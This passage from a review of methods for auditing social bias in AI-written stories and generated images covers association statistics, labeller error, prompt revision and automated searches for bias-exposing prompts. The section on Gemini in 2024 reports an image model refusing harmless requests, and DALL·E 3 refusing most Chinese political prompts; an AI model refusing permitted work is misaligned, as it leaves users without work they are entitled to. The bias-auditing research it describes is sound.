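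That is a small check for a study in ten languages. Random mistakes would mostly make real associations harder to detect, but a labelling model could reproduce the stereotypes under study. If it labelled a cleaner as an immigrant because of a Spanish name, it would create an association that the story did not contain. The instructions told the models not to infer one attribute from another, but the check was too small to show how well they followed this rule, and it did not cover the other eight languages.

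For each model, the researchers then built a contingency table for every pair of attributes. One table might have a row for each religion in the prompts, a column for each professional field in the stories, and a count in each cell. They first tested whether the columns depended on the rows. With 19 × 18 = 342 tables per model, about 17 could pass a 5 percent threshold by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05*k*/*m*, and treats every result up to that rank as significant. Here *m* was the number of tests that shared the same prompted attribute.

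A table also had to show a reasonably strong association, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The minimum was 0.3/√*d*, where *d* is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For six religions and 11 professional fields, the minimum is 0.3/√5, or about 0.13.

The researchers tested each cell for over-representation in the tables that passed. Cells in the same table depend on each other, because a character who works in finance is not counted under farming, so the researchers used the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This correction divides the earlier threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of cells in the table. For 66 cells, the divisor is almost five.

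### Lift and its blind spot

A cell also needed a lift of at least 2. Lift compares how often a trait appears in one group with how often it appears overall:

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*)

Suppose a model gives jobs in business, finance or law to 90 of its 360 Jewish characters (25 percent) and to 10 percent of characters overall. The lift is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, so the association passes. Lift measures how much a group stands out rather than how common the stereotype is, so a trait that rises from 1 percent overall to 2.5 percent in a group has the same lift, even though a reader would seldom see it.

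The cutoff also cannot flag a trait that more than half of all characters have. P(*b* | *a*) cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1/P(*b*), which is below 2 whenever P(*b*) is above one half. If 60 percent of a model's characters are men, the highest possible lift for "man" is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Every builder could be a man without triggering the cutoff. Lift for "woman", with a share of up to 40 percent, could still reach 2.5. The method is therefore better at finding stereotypes about less common traits than at finding groups in which every character has a common trait.

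### Which associations count as harmful

Across all models, the procedure found 1,580 different associations, many of them harmless, such as children being students. To decide which were harmful, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 on whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, which gave about eight ratings per association. Associations with a median rating of 4 or more were counted as harmful.

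By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, alongside roughly 200 benign ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models gave non-binary characters a disproportionate number of jobs in the arts. In nine models, Jewish characters were disproportionately likely to work in business, finance or law, and in 12, characters with those jobs were disproportionately likely to be Jewish.

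The totals are less convincing than these examples. The raters saw only pairs of labels, not the stories, and some of their judgements are odd. They rated the association between poor health and disability, which all 23 models produced, as harmful, but the one between being a child and being homeless as benign. The totals also depend on how much detail a model writes, because a story that doesn't mention religion adds nothing to the tables on religion. This could partly explain why models with higher scores on a public leaderboard produced somewhat more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Model size made no detectable difference.

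The choice of raters also affects the counts, especially for stories in Hindi or Arabic. The raters were British, and about 90 percent were White. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a uniform panel gives a consistent standard, and that their counts are lower bounds because British raters may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. But British raters may also object to associations that readers elsewhere consider neutral, so the true count for another country could be higher or lower. The researchers published the associations, so a panel in India could rate them without the need for new stories.

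The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human averages, where 1 would mean the same order from least to most harmful. This agreement is closer than it may seem, because even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.8. Each human average came from about eight raters, who typically differed by about a point, so the averages are noisy. Compared with the British raters, the models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration as less harmful and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful, though these average gaps were at most about 0.3 points. But income and education were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a developer who relies on a model to check its own stories may miss some of the most common problems.

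### Prompt language and fairness instructions

Many of the stereotypes depended on the language of the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues analysed each of the ten languages separately and found that about half of the cases in which a model produced a harmful association were confined to one or two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers tie to developing countries. Other associations, such as that between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

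They dropped the lift cutoff for this analysis because the mix of character origins varied by language. Among characters with a stated origin, 84 percent were South Asian in Hindi stories and 80 percent were Latin American in Portuguese ones. The same conditional share would therefore produce a different lift in each language.

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the prejudices of the culture that the language suggests, and direct more harmful associations at that culture's minorities. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Of the 26 comparisons for minority groups with enough data, seven showed a significant increase, four a significant decrease and 15 neither. The clearest increase was for Latin Americans in English. However, they made up 37 percent of the characters with a stated origin in English stories, so the tests had more data for detecting an association.

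Unexpectedly, models produced more harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages where Christianity is the majority religion than in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. In the English stories, 78 percent of Christian characters had low incomes and 46 percent came from South or Central America. The apparent stereotype about Christians is probably largely about poor Latin American migrants. A table of two attributes can't separate the effect of religion from the effects of income and origin, and the same problem could affect many of the other associations.

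The researchers also tested whether instructions reduce stereotyping, using a smaller set of 3,555 prompts. A request for "fairness and objectivity" had no measurable effect. An instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the associations found in at least two models by 17 percent, from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell by 14 percent, from 94 to 81, but this was not statistically significant after correction. The instruction seems to have weakened associations in general, with no sign that it worked better on the harmful ones.

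### Descriptions in two-character stories

StereoTales can find unexpected combinations, but only among its 79 values. It has no category for a character who is nervous, supportive or determined. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) took the descriptions from the stories themselves in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, which first appeared in August 2025. They asked three small open models for stories about two characters from different groups in one of 87 places, such as Emily and John at a school. Each experimental setting produced 29,580 stories covering gender, race and religion.

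Another model listed each character's main features and split compound descriptions into simpler ones. Software then merged phrases with similar meanings, so that two ways of saying "friendly banter" counted as one. A check by the researchers on 50 stories found that 93 percent of the extracted features were correct. To decide whether a description *Y* was distinctive of group *A*, they calculated

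*S*(*Y*, *A*) = (*n*_A − *n*_min) / *N*_A

where *n*_A is the number of *A*'s characters with that description, *n*_min is the lowest number for any other group, and *N*_A is the total number of *A*'s characters. The score had to be above zero, and a chi-squared test had to show that the description's frequency differed between groups. A final step removed descriptions that are true by definition, such as "female" for women.

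In these two-character stories, the Llama 3.2 3B model tended to describe women as nervous in legal and political settings. In healthcare settings, it tended to describe women as anxious and men as supporting a friend. When it wrote about one character at a time, "determined" was one of the traits it associated most strongly with women. A test that uses only one kind of story could therefore misrepresent how a model depicts women. Pan and colleagues also found associations that a list of familiar stereotypes might omit, such as one between Black characters and entrepreneurship.

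The method is useful for generating hypotheses but too permissive to confirm them. It compares each group with the lowest-scoring one, so a description can count as "distinctive" of nearly every group. If "anxious" applies to 30 White, 28 Asian, 27 Black and 10 Middle Eastern characters out of 100 each, the first three groups all get a positive score. In the actual results, anxiety in legal and political settings was among the top associations for both White and Asian characters. The method also tested many descriptions at a 5 percent significance threshold without adjusting for the number of tests, so the hundreds of associations reported for each group probably include some that arose by chance.

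Prompts that asked for negative experiences nearly doubled the number of associations for women (from 277 to 524) and men (from 167 to 329). The effect for race was small and inconsistent, and the number for Asian characters fell from 684 to 674.

### Missing female characters in animal stories

Some biases concern which characters appear at all. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. The prompt gave no hint of the animal's gender. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal in each of the 23,800 stories.

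The models used "it" or no pronoun for the animal in 57.2 percent of the stories. They made the animal male in 40.6 percent and female in 2.2 percent, or 513 stories. More than half of the female animals were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

Finkley and colleagues compared these results with 1,327 continuations written by people, mostly readers of the data journalism site The Pudding. The people saw only the river version, so the fairest comparison uses the models' river stories. The last column of the table gives the share of gendered animals that were female.

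| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
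| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In the river stories, people made the animal female almost five times as often as the models did. Finkley and colleagues give a factor of six, but that compares the human river stories with the models' stories from all four settings. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did, but the difference was much smaller. People wrote three times as many male animals as female ones, so the human figures are not a standard of fairness. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books also found that most of the common animals were usually male.

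Searching these stories for associations would have led to a different conclusion. Cats were one seventh of the animals but 53.2 percent of the female ones, a lift of about 3.7, so a cutoff of 2 would flag the link between cats and femininity. Dogs were male in 66.6 percent of stories, against 40.6 percent for all animals, but that lift of 1.6 would fall below the cutoff. The main finding would be that models stereotype cats as female, even though cats were the animal for which the models came closest to including females at all. Lift compares each group with the model's own average, so it can't detect a skew in that average. To detect that a group is missing, a researcher needs an outside baseline, such as equal shares or stories written by people.

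Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language contributes to the absence of female characters. They suspect that developers train models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases, which removes female characters but leaves many male ones. This is a hypothesis, since they had no access to the training, and the differences between models give it little support. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet the female share of its gendered animals was close to the human share. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the least neutral and had very few female animals. Mistral Medium fits the hypothesis better, with high neutrality and almost no female animals.

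It is also debatable whether leaving an animal's gender unstated is a fault. "It" is ordinary English for a pig, and a child can imagine the character as a girl. If the story has pictures, they may show the character's gender anyway. The stronger complaint is that about 95 percent of the animals with a gender were male. A developer could correct that imbalance without making the models use "it" any less.

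## Counting who appears in images made from neutral prompts

An image generator can hardly draw an engineer's face without giving viewers some impression of gender, age and ethnicity, whereas a writer can leave a character's gender unstated. If the prompt doesn't specify these traits, the generator supplies them. An auditor can therefore generate many images from neutral prompts, count how often each group appears and compare the shares with a baseline.

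### From seeds to an estimated share

The auditor starts with a fixed list of prompts, such as "a photo of an engineer" and the same phrase with other jobs. They run each prompt many times, changing only the seed so that each image starts from different noise. A person or an attribute classifier then labels each figure's apparent gender, and often their apparent age and skin tone or ethnicity. The auditor calculates each group's share and compares it with the baseline.

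Suppose that 24 of 30 images of engineers show men. The observed share is 80 percent, but another 30 seeds would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval shows which underlying rates are compatible with the count. For an observed share *p* among *n* images, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30 this comes to 0.766 ± 0.139, or about 63 to 90 percent. The interval excludes 50 percent, so the generator fails against a baseline of equal shares. If men held 85 percent of engineering jobs, however, the same 30 images could not show whether the generator exaggerated the imbalance, reproduced it or softened it. With 240 men in 300 images, the interval would narrow to about 75 to 84 percent, and the auditor could say that the generator drew slightly fewer men than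 the statistics suggest.

Generating more images with different seeds does not correct for a poorly worded prompt. In Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, the open generator Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Two auditors who each used one of these prompts would report opposite biases, however many images they made. An audit therefore needs at least several wordings, and automated searches can try far more.

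### Mistakes by the labeller

Classifiers usually make more mistakes on one group than on another, and this shifts the measured share. Suppose a classifier is right for 95 percent of men and 85 percent of women, and that exactly half the figures are men. It labels 95 percent of the men as men, along with 15 percent of the women:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55

The audit reports 55 percent men for a generator with no skew. Using more images would narrow the interval around this wrong figure. With 10,000 images, it would run from about 54 to 56 percent and exclude the true value of 50 percent. The size of the error also depends on the true share. A generator that drew only women would appear to draw 15 percent men, while at a true share of 75 percent men the two kinds of mistake would cancel out.

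An auditor who knows both accuracies can reverse the calculation. Here the true share is (measured share − 0.15) / 0.80, which turns 55 percent back into 50. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, developed a correction from the same model of classifier error and tested it on about 9,000 hand-labelled faces from each of two older generators. Even with a gender classifier that was about 97 percent accurate on average, the measured share for one generator was off by 4.98 percent of the true value. The correction reduced that error to 0.62 percent. Some published methods for making generators fairer had reported improvements smaller than the uncorrected error. The correction depends on knowing the classifier's accuracies for the images being audited, and accuracies measured on portraits may not hold for other images, such as a welder wearing a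 mask.

### Clusters instead of identity labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tried to do without identity labels, arguing that an invented person has no true gender or ethnicity for a classifier to identify. They audited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, all since superseded, with the prompt "Photo portrait of a" followed by one of 146 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

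To interpret these pictures, Luccioni and colleagues first made a reference set of 2,040 images from 68 prompts that did name a group, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". The prompts combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender, including "non-binary person" and plain "person". A vision model converted each image into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar images. The researchers then assigned each job picture to a cluster, so a picture of an engineer was grouped with images whose prompts they knew rather than labelled "man" or "White". The largest cluster contained 40.1 percent of the job pictures, and its reference images came mainly from prompts for White people that specified a man or no gender.

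They also divided the jobs into fifths by women's share of each job's US workforce. The table compares that share with the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Jobs, by share of women | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
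| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

DALL·E 2 had the strongest skew towards men, with 6 percent of its pictures in the "woman" clusters for jobs that women and men hold in nearly equal numbers. In the fifth of jobs with the highest share of women, its figure was 56.3 percent, the closest of any model to equal shares but the furthest from the labour statistics, so the choice of baseline reverses the ranking. The results for ethnicity were similar. In the jobs with the most Black workers, 22.1 percent of workers were Black, while the "Black" clusters held 16.8 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5 percent of DALL·E 2's.

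The table brings back some of the labelling that the clusters were meant to avoid. The "woman" clusters include reference images from prompts for non-binary people, so 32.2 percent is not strictly a share of women, as 47.1 percent is. The reference images also come from the generators under test. If the generators draw "a Black woman at work" in one stereotyped way, a picture of a Black engineer who looks different could fall into another cluster. The method is more convincing for comparing generators than for measuring how far each is from the real workforce.

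### The dispute over amplification

A generator that produces too few images of women may be reproducing an imbalance in its training data or exaggerating it. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) describes early audits with neutral prompts, including one by Bianchi and colleagues that found that Stable Diffusion amplifies stereotypes. Seshadri and colleagues found this amplification puzzling, because models are trained to fit their data and there is no obvious reason this would exaggerate the data's biases.

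They could investigate because Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the job and generated 500 images with each of four prompts. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

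Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent in the generated ones, so the distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15. The average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

However, the captions were not comparable to the test prompts, because about 60 percent of the captions mentioned gender and none of the prompts did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68 percent of the images of female mechanics, against 30 percent for male mechanics. A search of the captions for "mechanic" therefore returns many pictures captioned "female mechanic", which probably had little effect on what the model generates for "mechanic" alone. Of the engineer images whose captions had no gender word, only about 10 percent showed women, the same share as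 in the generated images.

| Comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure understates amplification, because a prompt like "female mechanic" tells the generator which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. With both restrictions, the remaining gap was also statistically significant for two of the four prompts. Seshadri and colleagues therefore explain most, but not all, of the apparent amplification.

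Seshadri and colleagues' result changes the explanation for the skew, but users still see it. People often type short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer gets 10 percent women from a model whose training pictures of engineers were 25 percent women. The two groups also partly mean different things by amplification, since Bianchi and colleagues measured it against real-world statistics and Seshadri and colleagues against the training data. On the narrower question of whether the model itself adds gender bias, Seshadri and colleagues have the better evidence, at least for these versions of Stable Diffusion.

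Later work also attributes most of the bias to the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label about 200 million people pictured in one version of the LAION dataset. A linear fit based on how often each gender appeared with the relevant caption terms predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The rest could come from subtler patterns in the data, errors in the labels or the model itself. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) describes a training-data baseline as hard to estimate for the same reason. It avoids needing one by measuring how the gender balance for "lawyer" changes with the image-generation settings.

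### Dancers and mechanics in unrelated scenes

Most of these audits use prompts that describe a person only by job title, so the models might fall back on stereotypes only because the prompt gives no other detail. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing 92 roles in different scenes. Some prompts gave only the role, some added a place and activity that suited the job, and some added unrelated ones, such as a supermarket or a park. Four open generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each ran 18 prompts per role with ten seeds per prompt, producing 66,240 images in total. GPT-5 mini then labelled up to 30 features of each image, from gender and clothing to camera angle.

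For the most stereotyped roles, the scene made almost no difference to gender. Across all scenes, women made up 99 percent of nurses and, depending on the generator, 98 to 100 percent of dancers. Men made up 97 to 100 percent of carpenters and 94 to 100 percent of mechanics. The share of women among dancers differed by at most four percentage points between the three kinds of prompt. But Kolli and colleagues chose these examples from the most persistent associations, so the examples do not show what is typical of all 92 roles. For instance, women made up 86 percent of FLUX.1's housekeepers overall, and that share varied significantly with the scene.

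To summarise all the features, Kolli and colleagues measured how concentrated the labels were:

1 − *H* / log *k*, with *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of possible labels and *p*ᵢ is the share of images with label *i*. With two gender labels, the score is 0 for an even split, about 0.53 if nine of ten images show men, and 1 if all ten do.

Kolli and colleagues emphasise that concentration rose from 0.452 to 0.499 in unrelated scenes, but this is true only when the images of all roles are pooled. The average of the scores for each role fell slightly, from 0.724 to 0.694. To see how both can happen, suppose a generator draws only female nurses and only male mechanics. Each role scores 1, but the pooled images are evenly split and score 0. If an unrelated scene makes both roles 80 percent male, each role's score drops to 0.28 and the pooled score rises to 0.28. The scenes in the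 experiment seem to have similarly pulled different roles towards a common default, without strengthening individual stereotypes on average. The data do support the more modest claim that a new scene often fails to remove a strong gender association.

Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3 percent of the associations between roles and labels did not change detectably when they reworded the prompt or swapped the place or activity. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1 percent of the images made from the role alone, and a label that rare has little room to change. High concentration also does not prove harm, as they acknowledge. A model may often show welders in gloves, for example, because welders wear them for protection.

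Their gender results appear to conflict with *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark in which images from seven of eight generators were fairly balanced by sex but had little racial diversity. Stable Diffusion XL was among the seven, yet in the scene experiment it produced only female dancers and only male carpenters. Averaging could explain the difference, because 50 female dancers and 50 male carpenters make a balanced set of 100 pictures. The benchmarks' different prompts and labels could also explain it. Either way, an auditor should report the gender split for each occupation before any overall figure.

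### Stereotypes introduced by prompt revision

Kolli and colleagues sent their prompts directly to the generators. Commercial services commonly rewrite prompts first, and users usually cannot see the revised prompt or turn the revision off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied this revision in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which return the revised text to developers.

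The revision can specify who appears in the image, so the image generator may receive a prompt that is no longer neutral. Imagen 4 changed "a couple" to a man and a woman embracing on a beach. DALL·E 3 changed "a family" to an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler.

Urman and colleagues mainly examined how prompt revision treats different countries. They wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in English with no country named. They also made 31 versions of each that named a country or territory in a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. After revision, they compared the embedding of each prompt that named a country with that of the version that named none. The distance was smallest for the United States in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and went as high as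 0.47 for Finland. Some distance is desirable, since a living room in Finland may well look different from one in Texas. The low distance for the United States suggests that revised prompts already describe somewhat American settings when no country is named.

The added words are stronger evidence of stereotyping. For Finland and Switzerland, at least one of the ten most distinctive additions, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in more than three quarters of the prompts, whatever the subject. DALL·E 3 showed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. It showed an Egyptian doing sports as a runner beside the Nile, with the pyramids behind.

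To test whether the revision causes stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open generators that don't revise prompts, FLUX.2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts were in English and covered Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions. Each pair used the same generator and settings, so a consistent difference must come from the text. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the revised prompts, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones in the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

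This is good evidence that revision can introduce stereotypes, though it covers only one reviser and two substitute generators. It does not show how much of the stereotyping in the commercial services' own pictures comes from revision. In an additional test on Switzerland, revision also moved the pictures further from the plain English baseline. But any extra detail in a prompt might do that, so the objects that appeared are more informative than the overall distance.

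The design would work equally well for gender. An auditor could generate images from the prompt "an engineer" and from its revised version, then count the women in each set. The method depends on companies continuing to disclose the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

### Gemini's overcorrection in 2024

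A company can also overcorrect when it tries to make its pictures more diverse. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused Gemini's images of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after the feature launched. Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures included racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era and non-White Founding Fathers of the United States, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024).

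Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests like "football players" or "someone walking a dog" because its users live all over the world. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image generator or both, so outsiders cannot tell which stage caused the problem.

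This system could have scored very well in an audit that used only neutral prompts. Its pictures of dog walkers may well have shown different groups in nearly equal shares, but it failed on prompts that specified a group or a historical setting. An auditor therefore needs to add such prompts and check whether the picture matches the request. Raghavan's examples, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", would be a useful start if the auditor tried each job with both groups and counted refusals separately.

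Refusals can distort a count in other ways too. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about China in simplified Chinese and under 17 percent of those about the English-speaking countries. Any statistic on how it depicts Chinese politicians therefore covers only the minority of prompts it accepted.

### What appearance cannot establish

Almost all of these counts depend on labels that a person or program assigned from appearance. A generated figure has no self-identified gender, ancestry or nationality, so the label can only record how a viewer is likely to see it. This is often the right thing to measure for representational harm, because a viewer who sees only male-looking engineers absorbs the impression that engineers are men. It is a poor match for labour statistics, which record how workers describe themselves. Someone who reports being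 Hispanic may look White to a labeller, so part of a gap between the images and the workforce can come from the difference in method.

Viewers also disagree, especially about ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 between people and the classifier, so better software would not solve the problem. Disagreements were frequent among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. A reported change of a few percentage points in the share of Latino figures could easily depend on who labelled the images.

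Gender labels are more consistent, partly because the categories exclude the difficult cases. Seshadri and colleagues dropped every image for which the classifier's confidence in "man" or "woman" was below 90 percent, which would remove many androgynous faces. In *Stable Bias*, about 98 percent of the automatic captions contained a gendered word and none used "non-binary". Such audits cannot show that non-binary people are missing, and nobody could count non-binary people by appearance, since being non-binary doesn't depend on how someone looks.

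A labeller can introduce the stereotype under study, as with the automatic labels in StereoTales. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden, so it might count a half-hidden figure in scrubs as a woman. An auditor can test for this by cropping out the clothes and background and labelling the faces again.

Comparing two generators with the same labeller avoids some of these problems, but only if the labeller makes similar errors on both. Kolli and colleagues tested theirs on images whose prompts stated the attribute. Its labels matched the stated gender at least 99 percent of the time for all four generators, but they matched the stated skin tone only 50 percent of the time for FLUX.1, compared with 100 percent for Qwen-Image. Some of the FLUX.1 mismatches may have occurred because the generator didn't follow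 the prompt and the labeller correctly described the image. Until someone checks those images by hand, a measured difference in skin tone between FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image could come from the images or the labels.

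## Automated search for prompts that expose bias

A fixed list of prompts can reveal only the biases its author thought to test. Most image audits use job titles, so they cannot show whether a generator also draws more men when the prompt mentions a computer screen or a saxophone. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of a fixed test covers cases a model already handles well, and that developers can adapt to a test once it is public. Several groups have therefore automated the choice of prompts. A program tries some prompts, measures the bias in the results and uses the measurements to choose the next prompts.

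### Steering the search with an image generator's activations

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, developed Bias-Guided Prompt Search for diffusion models. The auditor first chooses a group to search for, such as men. A language model proposes readable prompts that do not mention gender, and classifiers estimate from the image generator's activations whether an unfinished picture will show a man. The score of a prompt *s* for a target attribute *a* is

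log P(*s*) + *λ* log(average of P(*a* | *s*, noise))

Here P(*s*) is the language model's probability for the prompt, and the average is over ten different starting noises. The weight *λ* sets how much bias counts relative to fluency. Suppose that the log probability is −2 for a prompt ending "with a cup of tea" and −6 for one ending "with intense focus", and that the classifier predicts 50 and 90 percent men, respectively. With *λ* = 1, the scores are −2.7 and −6.1, so the tea prompt ranks higher. With *λ* = 10, they are −8.9 and −7.1, so the focus prompt ranks higher.

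The program builds each prompt one token at a time:

1. It starts from a phrase such as "A photo of a person working as a".
2. The language model extends the current partial prompts to make 100 candidates.
3. The image generator processes each candidate with ten partly denoised pictures, and the program calculates the scores.
4. The program keeps the ten best candidates and returns to step 2, until the prompts end or reach 20 tokens.

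One prompt takes up to 20,000 passes through the image generator, or about 2.4 minutes on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Plitsis and colleagues compared 100 searched prompts with prompts from three simpler sources. They removed prompts that revealed the person's gender, generated ten images from each remaining prompt and labelled the images with a separate classifier. The table gives the percentage of men. Two columns show results for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, one by retraining its text encoder and the other by adjusting its activations during generation.

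| Source of prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Retrained version | Adjusted version | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of jobs | 53% | 49% | 31% | 61% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% | 73% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% | 90% |
| Bias-guided search | 91% | 76% | 67% | 95% |

The retrained version looked balanced on the fixed list, but the searched prompts produced 76 percent men, which is good evidence that the retraining had not removed the bias from prompts unlike those on the list. However, simply telling the language model to favour men produced 73 percent. The margins of error are about five points, so the classifiers added little here. They were more useful for finding prompts that went against a generator's usual tendency. In Stable Diffusion XL, the searched prompts produced 83 percent women, compared with 50 percent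 for the simple instruction.

On two newer generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the simple instruction beat the search for both men and women. To save computing time, Plitsis and colleagues used only one starting noise per candidate on these models, which may have weakened the search. An auditor should still try the instruction first, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't require access to activations.

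The words "focusing", "thoughtful", "computer" and "saxophone" were among those that increased the share of men, while "library", "garden", "cozy" and "tending" increased the share of women. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. The prompts that the search found for Black people described a jazz musician and an urban artist, but also a violent crime suspect in a police precinct.

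Some of the prompts meant to be neutral still suggest a gender. One describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress and pearls, so if the generator draws a woman, that is little evidence of a stereotype about engineers. The filter for prompts that revealed gender removed 20 percent of those behind the 95 percent figure, but it may have missed others, since a published example about a doctor still contains the word "her".

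Prompts found by the search can also help reduce bias. Plitsis and colleagues gave the retrained version extra training on these prompts. Prompts from a new search for male bias then produced 47 percent men, compared with 71 percent after the same amount of extra training on ordinary job prompts.

### Evolving prompts that produce uniform images

*MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts whose images leave out plausible interpretations of any kind, so unlike Bias-Guided Prompt Search, it doesn't need a target group. For each prompt, a language model writes 15 more specific versions. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a male doctor, a female doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room. The image generator makes 15 pictures from the original prompt, and CLIP measures the similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between version *i* and picture *j*.

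The program finds the most similar picture for each version and takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 similarities, which allows for a few poor matches. It then repeats this in reverse, finding the most similar version for each picture. The score is the average of the two results divided by the average of all the similarities, and a lower score means more bias.

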